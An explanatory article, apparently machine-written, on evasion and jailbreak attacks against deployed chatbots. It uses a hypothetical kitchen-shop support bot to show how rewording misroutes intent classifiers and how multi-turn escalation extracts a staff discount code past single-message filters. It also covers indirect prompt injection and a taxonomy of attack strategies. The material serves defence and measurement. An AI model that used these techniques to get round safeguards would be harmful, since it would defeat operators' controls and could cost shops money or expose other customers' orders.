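# Evasion attacks on deployed chatbots: how conversations defeat safeguards and how the attacks are detected

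## What counts as an evasion attack on a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. Companies use chatbots to answer customers, help staff and search documents. Because a language model can produce almost any text, operators add safeguards: input filters, instructions about what the bot may do, and output filters. An evasion attack is an input, or a series of inputs, that someone writes so that a deployed chatbot's safeguards wrongly treat it as acceptable and allow what they are meant to block.

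The idea of an evasion attack comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way learning systems generalise from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces part of the field's history to 2004, when two groups of researchers showed that a spammer could alter a message so that a simple spam filter misclassified it. In 2013 two other groups independently found an efficient way to compute inputs that neural networks would misclassify. In image recognition, a change too small for a person to notice could make a network put a picture in a category the attacker chose. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

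Attackers outside the laboratory often don't use mathematical methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring images. A customer who rewords a request until a support bot grants it is doing something similar.

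### Poisoning and extraction

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a system that is already in use. Poisoning attacks instead interfere with training, either by planting or altering training data or by tampering with the model itself. In *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*, Chen, Ivanov and colleagues poisoned 2% of the data for four chatbot models to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that common chat interjections triggered in at least 96% of attempts.

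Model extraction is harder to tell apart from evasion, since it too works through queries to a system in use, but the attacker's goal is to learn about the model or make a working copy of it. According to MITRE's *ATlAS* (2020), a public, still updated catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, attackers usually collect the model's answers to many queries and train a second model to imitate them. Vassilev and colleagues add that extraction is often a step toward another attack, because an attacker who knows a model's inner workings can compute stronger adversarial inputs. A run of strange but harmless queries to a support bot may therefore be preparation for evasion, which begins when someone sends an input meant to get past a safeguard.

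### A disputed name

Current reference works use "evasion" more narrowly. Vassilev and colleagues list it among the attacks on predictive AI systems, which assign labels or numbers. For generative systems, which produce content, they use "direct prompting attack" for an attack by the system's own user, and "jailbreak" for a direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on output. MITRE likewise separates the two types of system. In release 2026.07 of its catalogue, "Evade AI Model" applies only to predictive AI, and "LLM Jailbreak" applies to generative AI and to agents, which are models that act through software tools.

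*Threats through use*, by the security foundation OWASP, acknowledges that a crafted prompt also fools a model through its input, but notes that people typically call this direct prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) objected that NIST's previous edition wrongly classified jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition lists both as direct prompting attacks.

The wider sense of "evasion" is the useful one for someone protecting a bot, because a deployed bot usually contains both a predictive model and a generative model. The first sorts the incoming message, the second answers it, and one message may have to get past both. Although the NIST taxonomy separates attacks on the two kinds of model, its chapter on evasion includes an attack on chatbots in which a request got an answer when the forbidden word was drawn as a picture with keyboard characters, but not when the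 word was typed plainly.

The wider sense needs two adjustments. First, research on images usually requires an adversarial example to look like some original picture, but a person attacking a chatbot has no original to imitate. The input only has to keep enough of its meaning for the reply to be useful. Second, MITRE's entry on jailbreaks includes changes to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, but editing weights doesn't involve sending an input to a working bot. As a form of evasion, a jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse or its operator instructed it to refuse.

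### One message through a shop's support bot

A hypothetical online shop sells kitchen goods. Its support bot answers questions about orders and returns, and it can start refunds through a payment tool. An employee has put the current staff discount code into the bot's instructions so that it can recognise the code when a colleague types it. Under the shop's written policy, the bot must not reveal a staff discount code to anyone or approve a refund above $100, which is a decision for a human.

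A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, asks for a refund, and adds that somebody at the shop promised the staff price on a replacement. This latest message first goes to an intent classifier, a model that labels it with one purpose from a fixed set, such as "refund" or "order status". Here the label is "refund", and it determines which instructions and tools the bot gets. An attack on the classifier causes a request to be misrouted. For example, a request that belongs under "staff matters", where the bot would demand a login, might instead be labelled "refund" and give the bot access to the payment tool.

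An input filter then either blocks the text or passes it to the model. The filter may be a list of words, a test of how improbable the text is as language, or a guard model, which is a separate model that labels messages or replies as safe or unsafe. It also usually checks only the latest message. An attacker who gets past the filter has reached the model but has not yet obtained anything forbidden.

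The operator's instructions work differently. They are text, often called the system prompt, that the model receives before the conversation. The text includes the two rules, but no separate mechanism enforces them. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a language model takes in instructions and data through the same channel, and they compare this to SQL injection, an old weakness in which a database carries out commands typed into a form. A successful attack here makes the model follow the customer's text where it conflicts with the shop's, and the customer gets the code or a $400 refund.

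The model's trained refusals are the layer beneath the instructions. The developer has trained the model to decline certain requests, such as help with violence, whatever the operator says. The model can base these refusals on as much of the conversation as fits into its input. But the developer did not train it to enforce the shop's refund limit. Training may have taught the model to generally keep its instructions confidential, but the shop's two rules depend mostly on the instructions and the filters. Defeating the trained refusals matters most to an attacker who wants a free general-purpose model.

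The draft reply goes to an output filter, which in some designs also receives the conversation before it. The filter for the staff code can be very simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe defences against the theft of system prompts that search the reply for a particular phrase or compare its word sequences with those of the prompt. They warn that no one has yet shown such defences to be rigorous. An attack on this filter gets the chatbot to reveal the code in a form that the filter does not match.

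Finally, the shop monitors accounts by checking the logs of many conversations, usually after the replies have gone out. These checks can reveal that one account has asked for the staff code in nine separate chats. The shop can then ban the account, ask for proof of identity or repair the weakness. An attacker who evades this layer has more time before the shop takes any of these steps.

The six layers of protection may not fail independently. Suppose that an input filter and an output filter each miss one attack in ten. If their errors were unrelated, one attack in a hundred would pass both, but if the same wording defeats both, the figure could be close to one in ten. Vassilev and colleagues raise this concern about detectors built on language models, whose failures may coincide with those of the model they monitor. They recommend designing systems on the assumption that the model will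 sometimes produce malicious output. The shop would therefore take the staff code out of the instructions and set the $100 limit in the payment software, where chat messages cannot change it.

### Attacker and defender in symbols

Most of these layers judge one message or one reply. To describe an attack that develops over time, one needs a notation for the conversation as a whole. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, provide one, which in slightly simplified symbols runs as follows. A conversation is a sequence of turns,

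C = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

where each turn xₜ is one message together with its role, user or assistant. Write Cₜ for the conversation up to and including turn t. The attacker controls the user's turns and draws each one from a policy π that depends on everything so far:

uₜ ~ π( · | Cₜ₋₁).

This describes an adaptive attacker, who changes the next message based on what the bot or its safeguards just did. Pasting in a fixed script is the special case in which π does not depend on the bot's replies.

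The defender computes a score after each turn,

pₜ = g(Cₜ),

which estimates the probability that the conversation is an attack, and raises an alarm at the first turn where pₜ reaches a threshold τ. If the score never gets there, no alarm comes. A filter that judges single messages fits the same scheme, with a function g that discards everything except the latest turn. That restriction gives an attacker a reason to spread an aim over several turns, a multi-turn attack.

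The timing of an alarm matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose a customer writes at turns 1, 3, 5 and 7, the scores after those turns are 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.75, and the bot gives away the staff code in its reply at turn 6. With a threshold of 0.7, the alarm comes at turn 7, after the bot has revealed the code. With a threshold of 0.3, it comes at turn 5, in time for the shop to hold back the reply. A score computed at the end of the chat would count as a correct detection under either threshold.

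The notation doesn't specify what the attacker knows. Someone using a chat window sees replies and refusals but not the score or the threshold, so this is close to what Vassilev and colleagues call a black-box attack. They report that recent black-box methods typically succeed against ordinary classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. Few people would type that many messages by hand, but a script can send them in an afternoon, and account monitoring might detect the volume.

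### Attempts and successes

An attack succeeds when the attacker obtains a result that the operator's policy forbids, so the policy must be specific enough to judge whether that happened. "Be careful with discounts" is too vague, but the shop's rule about codes settles most cases. If the bot invents a code that does not work, the attack has failed, however alarming the reply looks, because the customer has gained nothing. If the bot reveals half of a real code, the rule as written does not settle whether the attack succeeded, and the shop should amend it before counting successful attacks. If the bot writes that it has approved a $400 refund and the payment software rejects the transfer, the attack has still succeeded, because the second rule forbids the approval as well as the payment.

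An input counts as an attempted attack if someone crafted it to get past a safeguard, even if it fails. Most attempts may fail, but they are still worth detecting because the same person may try again. Datasets do not always distinguish attempted attacks from successful ones. Hu and colleagues note that some label a conversation as a jailbreak as soon as the user shows malicious intent, while others require that the assistant produced forbidden content. The choice changes what a detector's error figures mean. Under the stricter label, a failed attempt counts as harmless, so correctly detecting it is scored as a false alarm.

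### Borderline cases

Suppose a customer asks how to kill the alarm on an oven timer, and the input filter blocks the message because it contains the word "kill". This is a false positive, the opposite error from evasion, because the filter blocked a harmless request. If the customer then rewords the question and gets an answer, they have changed an input to get a different result from the filter, as an attacker would. This is still not an attack, because the customer obtained nothing that the policy forbids. Conversations like this one are useful for testing a detector because they are hard negatives, harmless examples that resemble attacks.

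In another chat, a customer spends forty turns on recipes and a faulty mixer, and the bot becomes steadily more obliging until it offers a $300 refund that nobody requested. The reply breaks the policy and costs the shop money, but nobody crafted an input to cause it. Vassilev and colleagues likewise exclude from their taxonomy flaws that cause failures without an adversary. However, an attacker could produce much the same transcript on purpose, and a reviewer can't always tell from the log which of the two happened. It is sensible to treat the reply as a failure in either case, and to call the conversation an attack only if the user's messages give grounds for it.

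A third party can also carry out an evasion attack by hiding instructions in text the bot reads. Suppose a shop's bot looks up product reviews before it answers, and someone has posted a review containing a command addressed to the bot. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and stress that the user is often the victim. It meets the definition of evasion because someone has written an input so that a working bot's safeguards misjudge it. It does not fit the notation above, where the hostile text arrives in the user's turns. If the shop responded to an alarm by suspending the customer's account, it would punish the victim and leave the review in place.

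Whether lying about one's identity counts as evasion depends on what the lie defeats. If the shop's policy let the bot take a customer's word for a name and address, a thief who gave someone else's details would be committing ordinary fraud, because the bot would have applied its rules correctly to false facts, as a human clerk might. But if a customer gets the staff code by claiming to be the store manager, that is a jailbreak, because the claim has made the model break an instruction not to give the code to anyone. A false identity can also be evasion in the classical sense, when the target is an automated check. Vassilev and colleagues report that the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in order to claim unemployment benefits.

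### Counting errors

Once the shop has decided what counts as an attack, it can measure how well a detector finds attacks. Suppose staff read 1,000 past conversations and judge that 50 contained an attempted attack. They then run the detector over all 1,000 at a fixed threshold.

| | Detector raised an alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted attack | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless conversation | 19 | 931 | 950 |

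Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are real attacks, here 40 of 59, or about 68%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the detector flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. People easily confuse precision with the false-positive rate, but a low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee high precision. In this example, nearly a third of the flagged conversations are harmless.

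All three figures depend on the threshold. If the shop lowers it, the detector might catch 45 of the 50 attacks while flagging 95 harmless conversations. Recall would rise to 90% and the false-positive rate to 10%, but precision would fall to 32%. Any one figure is therefore a poor measure of a detector without the others. Hu and colleagues report 95.90% precision and 92.10% recall for their own detector on a test set of 14,038 conversations, which means it missed roughly 8 of every 100 jailbreaks. The recall may carry over to similar attacks elsewhere, but the precision may not, because it also depends on how common attacks are, and they are likely to be much rarer among a shop's customers than in a test set.

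Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden result. It measures the bot and its safeguards together, and it cannot be interpreted without knowing what counts as an attempt. Suppose the 50 attacking conversations came from 10 people and contained 200 hostile messages, and 5 of the conversations, by 4 different people, ended with a staff code or an oversized refund. The attack success rate is then 2.5% per message, 10% per conversation and 40% per attacker. The shop cannot calculate this rate from the detector's recall, because the five successful conversations may all be among the ten that the detector missed.

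## How intent classifiers and single-message filters are fooled

The intent classifier that routes messages in the shop's bot usually judges each message by itself. Google Cloud's documentation for Dialogflow CX, its bot-building platform, defines an intent as what the user wants in one turn. An attacker can therefore change the route through the bot by rewording a single message.

### From text to label

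Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification*, set out the usual steps as formulas. Software splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder, a neural network such as Google's BERT, turns the tokens into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. A final layer computes one raw score per intent, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For a message u,

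h = Encoder(u),

z = Wh + b,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the known intents. Training adjusts the encoder, the weights W and the offsets b until example messages get high probabilities for their correct labels. The classifier picks the intent with the highest probability and returns it if that probability exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it treats the message as out-of-scope, meaning that the message fits none of the known intents. A fallback handler then takes over. It may ask the customer to rephrase, call a human, or let a general language model answer.

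An intent classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 across the known intents, so a message that fits none of them may still get a high probability for one. Rasa's *Confidence and Fallback Intents*, documentation for an older version of its bot framework, warns that the score is not a true probability that the label is correct. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes the scores in its Lex bot service as relative rather than absolute and notes that they may change as it improves Lex, so a shop that rents its classifier should retest its threshold after updates.

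Suppose the shop sends a message to its fallback handler when the top label scores below 0.70, and its refund handler makes customers log in before it opens the payment tool. "I want a refund for my cracked kettle" scores 0.91 for "refund" and 0.04 for "general question", so the customer has to log in. "My kettle came cracked, so what happens about the money?" scores 0.46 for "refund" and 0.41 for "general question". "Refund" is still the top label, but its score is below the threshold, so the message goes to the fallback handler. The shop gave that handler every tool so that it could help with odd questions, but never added an identity check. The language model there correctly identifies the message as a refund request and starts a refund, possibly on somebody else's order.

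The rewording could succeed without making "general question" the top-scoring label. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their raw scores, and here that difference fell from about 3.1 to about 0.1. Any wording that gives every label low confidence sends the message to the fallback handler, which is therefore easier to reach than one particular wrong label. A customer can tell the wording worked if the bot doesn't ask for a login.

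Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would route this message correctly, but it would also send more wrongly labelled messages to handlers with tools. The underlying fault is that the system gives the customer more access, not less, when the classifier is uncertain. A permission check in the payment software would apply on both routes.

### Keyword filters and guard models

A keyword filter blocks any message that contains a word or pattern on a list of forbidden ones. It takes very little compute, and the operator can see exactly why it blocked a message. If the list contains "staff code", the filter stops that phrase but not "st4ff c0de" or "the number your employees type for their discount". The shop can add the altered spelling to the list, but the paraphrase is harder to stop because it contains no word that the shop would want to forbid.

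A guard model that reads one message works much like an intent classifier with only two labels. Some guard models are language models that write out the label and perhaps a reason. Because a guard model learns from examples, it can recognise many paraphrases that no list contains. But a message in a rare language or an unusual format may still fall on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary, the line between messages that get one label and messages that get the other. The model also can't take the rest of the conversation into account. "Yes, please write it out" is harmless if the bot has just offered a recipe, but it asks for something forbidden if the bot has just offered the staff code.

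### Changes of wording and spelling

Ordinary variation in language is enough to change how a classifier labels many messages. In *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) trained a BERT classifier on two public datasets: ATIS, which contains questions about air travel, and SNIPS, which contains commands to a voice assistant. Trained staff rewrote some of the test messages with synonyms, paraphrases and abbreviations, and software added common misspellings or put everything in capitals. The researchers then trained another classifier on a mixture of original and automatically altered messages. Accuracy on ATIS was as follows.

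| Test messages | Ordinary training | Training that included altered messages |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| Misspellings | 97.4% | 98.0% |
| Abbreviations | 85.5% | 89.2% |
| Paraphrases | 77.8% | 91.4% |
| Synonyms | 76.8% | 91.7% |
| All capitals | 72.2% | 98.3% |

The classifier had learned shortcuts from its training data, such as associating "flight" with one intent and "plane" with another, so swapping the words could change the label even where they meant the same thing. On SNIPS, which has a more varied vocabulary, synonyms and paraphrases did almost no harm. But capital letters cut accuracy on SNIPS from 98.3% to 23.3%, because BERT's tokenizer split unfamiliar capitalised words into fragments, often single letters. Which changes succeed depends on details of the training data and the tokens, so an outsider has to find the ones that work by trial and error.

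Averages like these understate the risk from an attacker, who can discard every rewording that fails. *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019) describes a similar search, done to test robustness. Software produced many paraphrases of each command, and the researchers kept those that changed the predicted intent. One of these replaced "restart" with "reboot" in a request about an alarm.

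Language models can also classify messages zero-shot, from a list of intents and an instruction but no training examples for the task, and they have different weaknesses. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 fairly small models (at most 9 billion parameters) on 500 messages from the voice-assistant dataset MASSIVE. Among the 28 models that labelled more than 30% of the unaltered messages correctly, lowercasing did not reduce accuracy, and swapping neighbouring words reduced it by 2.2 percentage points on average. Typos reduced it by 1.3 to 25.9 points, depending on the model. The most accurate model on unaltered text, at 71.8%, lost 11.7 points with typos, so accuracy on unaltered text is a poor guide to robustness. The study used only one random set of typos, and another set might change the ranking.

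Some of the errors came from the labels. For 21 of the 41 models, the most frequent mistake was labeling a request to play music as a question about music. A shop with separate intents for "refund" and "return" may create a similar overlap, and replacing the model won't necessarily fix it.

Other results from 2026 are more encouraging. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) converted 120 messages to synthetic speech, added noise and transcribed the result automatically. At the highest noise level, with a word error rate of about 29%, the accuracy of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 98.3% to 92.5%, while that of a simple classifier based on word counts fell from 92.5% to 80.0%. Unlike an attacker, however, noise doesn't adapt to its target. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) compared ways of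 sorting requests by subject and included adversarial prompts. Methods that used statistics of a language model's internal activity, without training a classifier, were generally more robust to adversarial prompts and to prompts that mixed several intents. Trained classifiers were better at fine distinctions, such as Java against Python code.

### Messages that fit no intent

Sometimes an intent classifier mislabels a message because none of its intents fit. To measure this, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built CLINC150, a dataset of 22,500 messages covering 150 intents and another 1,200 that fit none of them. A BERT classifier with an added "out-of-scope" label correctly labelled 96.9% of the in-scope test messages but recognised only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. With a confidence threshold instead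 of the added label, it recognised 52.3%. In both cases, it assigned the out-of-scope messages it missed to one of the 150 intents, and a bot would have acted on them.

Near misses, out-of-scope messages that resemble supported ones, are harder still to detect. Zhang and colleagues removed 5 of 15 banking intents from the training data and used messages with those intents as near misses. With ten training examples per intent, RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, recognised 95.6% of messages on unrelated subjects as out of scope, but only 86.4% of the near misses. Accuracy on the ten remaining intents was also lower in the near-miss test, at 76.6% against 89.2%, because the researchers set a separate threshold for each test and more legitimate messages fell below the near-miss threshold.

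More training data didn't remove the problem. When the classifier was trained on all the available examples, it became more confident in its wrong labels for near misses. In one test, the researchers hid words that two intents had in common, such as "bill" and "pay", and the classifier still labelled a question about when a water bill was due as "bill balance". Its confidence was 0.84, above the shop's threshold of 0.70, so the message would get through. An attacker can exploit this weakness by staying close to a permitted subject, without any odd spelling. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) reports the same difficulty for a newer kind of detector, which tracks how a language model's internal activity changes from layer to layer. Out-of-scope messages that resembled permitted ones in style were still much harder to recognise than messages from a different domain.

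On CLINC150, Rodrigues and Vas found that Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 85.6% of the out-of-scope messages, against 58.1% for a trained RoBERTa classifier, but was less accurate on ordinary messages, at 89.2% against 96.0%. In another test, they trained RoBERTa on 75 intents and gave it messages from 75 others. RoBERTa scored 0% because it could only return labels it had learned, while the language model scored 93.9% when given the list of new intents. The 85.6% may not hold for out-of-scope messages that closely resemble supported requests. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the dataset's out-of-scope messages and found that only 4 were related to banking.

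### Messages that depend on earlier turns

A short follow-up may have no clear meaning on its own. "Do the same for the other one" probably asks for another refund if the shop's bot has just refunded a kettle, but for another delivery change if it has just changed a delivery. Ganesh and colleagues excluded one dataset from their comparison because its single turns lacked enough context to identify the intent. A classifier that reads only the follow-up has to guess the intent or send the message to the fallback handler, and a keyword filter finds nothing to match.

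Bot platforms partly solve this by storing information between turns. According to Google Cloud's *Intent matching*, an active context from earlier in the conversation makes related intents more likely to match. In one Google Cloud example, a customer wants to activate a phone, and the bot asks for the last four digits of the number. The reply "1234" fills in that detail without needing its own intent.

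Stored details become dangerous when later steps treat them as verified. Suppose a customer logs in and gets a refund on her own order, 1001, and the bot stores the note "identity confirmed". She then writes "do the same for the other one, 1002", which is a stranger's order. If the refund handler reads the note but doesn't compare the new order with her account, it pays out again. The classifier labels both messages correctly, but the bot relies on a check that never covered order 1002. If the note had said "may refund order 1001", the second refund would have required a new check.

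### Early attacks on dialogue models

Earlier turns can also make an attack harder. In *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked DialoGPT, BART and T5, dialogue models much smaller than those in current chatbots. Small edits to the latest message hardly made the replies worse, because the models also relied on the unchanged chat history. The researchers therefore looked for edits that made replies longer as well as less relevant, replacing at most five words per message. Their search used gradients, which are quantities inside the model that indicate how much each word affects the output. A customer using a chat window has no access to them.

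Ren, Li and colleagues, in *Malevolence Attacks Against Pretrained Dialogue Models*, trained a program to keep, replace, delete or insert words in a message until DialoGPT gave an abusive reply. They also tested it on the 7-billion-parameter chatbots Vicuna and Alpaca. The edited message had to be fluent, close to the original in meaning and no more abusive. But in an example from the paper, a complaint about being insulted for having an opinion became "Why do I always have stupid opinions?", a change that passed the automatic similarity check even though any reader would notice it. The paper also cites an earlier finding that about 10% of DialoGPT's replies were malevolent without any attack, so a raw count of abusive replies would exaggerate the edits' effect.

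Since then, chatbots have begun using language models to classify intent. AWS announced in *Amazon Lex now supports LLMs as the primary option* (2025) that Lex bots could rely on a language model to identify intent and ask a follow-up question when the intent is unclear. This reduces the dependence on exact wording but adds a weakness that BERT classifiers don't have. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in the message about how to label it may influence the label. The operator can limit the damage by accepting only labels from the fixed list, so that the most an attacker can do at this layer is misroute the message.

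### Remedies at this layer

Text normalisation puts characters into a standard form before any check runs. It replaces lookalike letters, removes invisible characters and closes up odd spacing, and it may also lowercase the text or correct its spelling. It takes very little computing time. Lowercasing would probably have prevented most of the loss that capitals caused in Sengupta and colleagues' tests on ATIS, where most of the training text was in lower case. Normalisation can also lose information, because a spelling corrector can turn a brand name or a product code into an ordinary word. The shop should therefore keep the original text for looking up orders and run its filters on both versions. Normalisation doesn't help filters catch a paraphrase that is spelled correctly.

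Training on altered messages helps with paraphrases, and some of the benefit carries over to changes left out of the training, though capitalization needed its own examples. On ATIS, adding only synonyms raised accuracy on paraphrases from 77.8% to 91.0%. For Sengupta and colleagues, adding every type of change in equal amounts lengthened one training run from about 13 minutes to 22, which few teams would mind. But even the best mixture mislabeled about 8% of the synonym messages, and an attacker would search for those.

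Out-of-scope detection takes more work because good examples are scarce. Larson and colleagues raised BERT's recall from 40.3% to 59.2% by increasing the out-of-scope training messages from 100 to 250. Only about 69% of the messages that workers wrote to be out of scope were actually out of scope, so experts had to check them. Negative examples can also prevent correct matches to other intents. Google Cloud warns that adding "international calling" as a negative example, to protect an intent about international travel, would stop the phrase from matching an intent about international calls.

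A language model needs fewer examples than an ordinary classifier but is slower. Rodrigues and Vas measured a median of 981 milliseconds per message for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa, and the language model cost $0.25 per thousand messages. A common compromise is to use the language model only when the ordinary classifier's confidence is low, which AWS offers in Lex as a "fallback" mode. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built around a classifier that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. When every test message went to the language model, additional training raised the model's out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8%. Its precision was about 51%, so the bot could have handled roughly half of the messages it flagged.

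Consulting the language model only when the first classifier is unsure saves time and money, but an out-of-scope message that resembles an in-scope one may never reach the model if the classifier mislabels it with high confidence. Even a perfectly accurate out-of-scope detector will not stop a customer who asks for a refund on a stranger's order, because refunds are in scope.

A classifier can interpret a message like "do the same for the other one" if it also reads the recent turns. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes a prompt that contains the preceding utterances, the possible intents and an out-of-scope label. The longer input takes more time and money to process, and a trained classifier would need labelled conversations instead of single messages. An earlier topic can also cause the classifier to assign the wrong intent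 to a new message, and an attacker can use the earlier turns they wrote to make a false label look plausible. If the classifier receives only the last four turns, anything the customer wrote before them has no effect on the label. Detectors that read the whole history try to avoid this problem.

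## How a conversation gets past checks that clear each message

A filter that reads only the latest message can judge every message correctly and still let an attack through, because the forbidden aim may belong to the sequence and to no single message in it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, express this formally for a user who splits a harmful aim h into requests q₁ to qₖ:

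{q₁, …, qₖ} ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i.

Several messages together can be enough to accomplish a harmful goal even if each one is harmless alone. A filter that checks each message separately and labels it harmless is then right every time, so making it more accurate won't help it catch the attack. The chatbot's replies add to the problem, because a short follow-up can take its meaning from an earlier reply, which a filter for single user messages never receives.

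### Two customers with a late kettle

Suppose the shop's input filter gives each incoming message a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks any message that scores 0.50 or more. Two customers each write in about a kettle that is late. One wants the staff discount code, which is still in the bot's instructions. The other is worried because the kettle is a birthday present.

| User turn | Customer after the staff code | Score | Worried customer | Score |
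|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says that a kettle is four days late | 0.05 | Says that a kettle is four days late | 0.05 |
| 2 | Asks what the shop offers when a delivery is late | 0.08 | Asks what the shop does when a delivery is late | 0.07 |
| 3 | Asks which kinds of discount exist | 0.10 | Asks which couriers the shop uses | 0.09 |
| 4 | Asks how the last one on the list works | 0.12 | Asks how the last one on the list traces parcels | 0.11 |
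| 5 | Asks for a draft apology email granting her that discount, with a blank for the code | 0.15 | Asks for a draft enquiry to that courier, with a blank for the tracking number | 0.14 |
| 6 | Asks the bot to fill in the blank | 0.20 | Asks the bot to fill in the blank | 0.20 |

Every message passes the checks. In the chat about discounts, the bot's third reply ends its list with the staff discount, its fourth explains that employees type a code at the checkout, and its fifth is an email with a gap where the code goes. The sixth message doesn't mention staff, discounts or codes, but if the bot complies, the customer gets the code. In the other chat, the same message gets the worried customer the tracking number of her own parcel, which she is entitled to.

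The two final messages are identical, so any filter that reads only the final message must give both the same score, however well it is trained. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would block both. Adding up the scores doesn't help much either. The discount chat's total reaches 0.50 at the fifth message, but ten messages that score 0.05 each also total 0.50, so the sum mostly measures length. An alarm triggered by rising scores would go off for both customers, because both sets of scores rise at every step.

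A check that reads the earlier turns can identify what the blank stands for, but it needs the shop's policy to determine whether the chatbot may fill it in for this customer.

### Why earlier turns change the answer

Earlier turns affect whether the bot's language model complies with a request, as well as what the request means. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) reports a test of this on LLaMA-2 70b, an older open model, with the mild goal of getting it to write a paragraph containing a swearword. The researchers asked for a short history of English profanity, then for a history of the word, then for a paragraph using "it". The model complied 99.9% of the time. Compliance fell to 17.3% when they left out the first request, and to below 1% when they kept both earlier requests but named the word in the last one instead of writing "it".

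A test of one swearword on one old model is weak evidence about current bots. But the result is a concern for anyone who relies on single-message filters, because the version that succeeded was the one whose last message contained nothing for a filter to match.

*MT-JailBench* (2026) reports that early turns can establish a harmless context and a cooperative tone, and that the model may already have adopted part of that framing when the request becomes explicit. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that prompts which looked benign alone became effective attacks inside a dialogue. In controlled comparisons, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the aim across turns than on matched increases in context length or the number of queries, so length alone doesn't seem to explain why these attacks work.

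Two studies looked for the effect inside the model, and their results at first seem to disagree. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) took five successful escalation attacks on two versions of Llama-3-8B. They kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received. They had trained separate classifiers on the model's internal activity during single exchanges, and used them to label each token of the reply as harmful or benign. The more preceding turns the model received, the fewer tokens the classifiers labelled harmful.

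In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran three attack methods against three models of similar size and found that harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart over successive turns. Removing the conversation history generally made them harder to tell apart.

The two findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the bot's reply, using a standard learned from single exchanges, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message, using one learned from whole conversations. The model may therefore contain a signal of harm that a detector trained on single messages misses. Husieva and Alvarez also found that this signal was only weakly related to whether the attack succeeded, which might explain how a model can comply even when the signal is present. They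 did not test for causes, and they suggest that part of the trend may arise simply because late attack messages are often more explicit.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also pasted each conversation, including the bot's replies, into a single user message, and the classifiers gave nearly the same results. The content of the earlier replies evidently mattered more than who had written them. An attacker still benefits from having the bot write them, because a filter on user messages doesn't check the bot's replies.

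The user's messages in such an attack can look ordinary. Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, scored user messages one at a time with a detector that uses a model's gradients. On 149 successful automated escalation attacks, the detector ranked an attack above a real harmless chat only about half the time, which is no better than chance. On attacks written by people, however, scoring single messages worked better than scoring longer stretches of the same conversations. Single-message checks are therefore still worth running, because some multi-turn attacks contain a message that can be detected on its own.

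### Eight categories in one training set

Hu and colleagues sorted the 48,339 attack conversations in their detector's training set into eight categories.

| Category | What the user does | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing and disguise | Wraps the request in a respectable role, purpose or story | 24,392 | 50.5% |
| Escalating manipulation | Makes each request in a short chat a little more specific or harmful | 9,839 | 20.4% |
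| Gradual escalation | Starts on a harmless topic and steers towards a forbidden one | 4,986 | 10.3% |
| Refusal persistence | Rephrases a refused request until the model complies | 4,657 | 9.6% |
| Task decomposition | Breaks the aim into parts that look innocent | 2,095 | 4.3% |
| Prompt injection and other strategies | Tells the model to ignore its instructions, or uses a rarer method | 1,214 | 2.5% |
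| Sudden adversarial insertion | Places one hostile message late in a harmless chat | 903 | 1.9% |
| Context narrowing | Asks at the end for earlier content in a harmful form | 253 | 0.5% |

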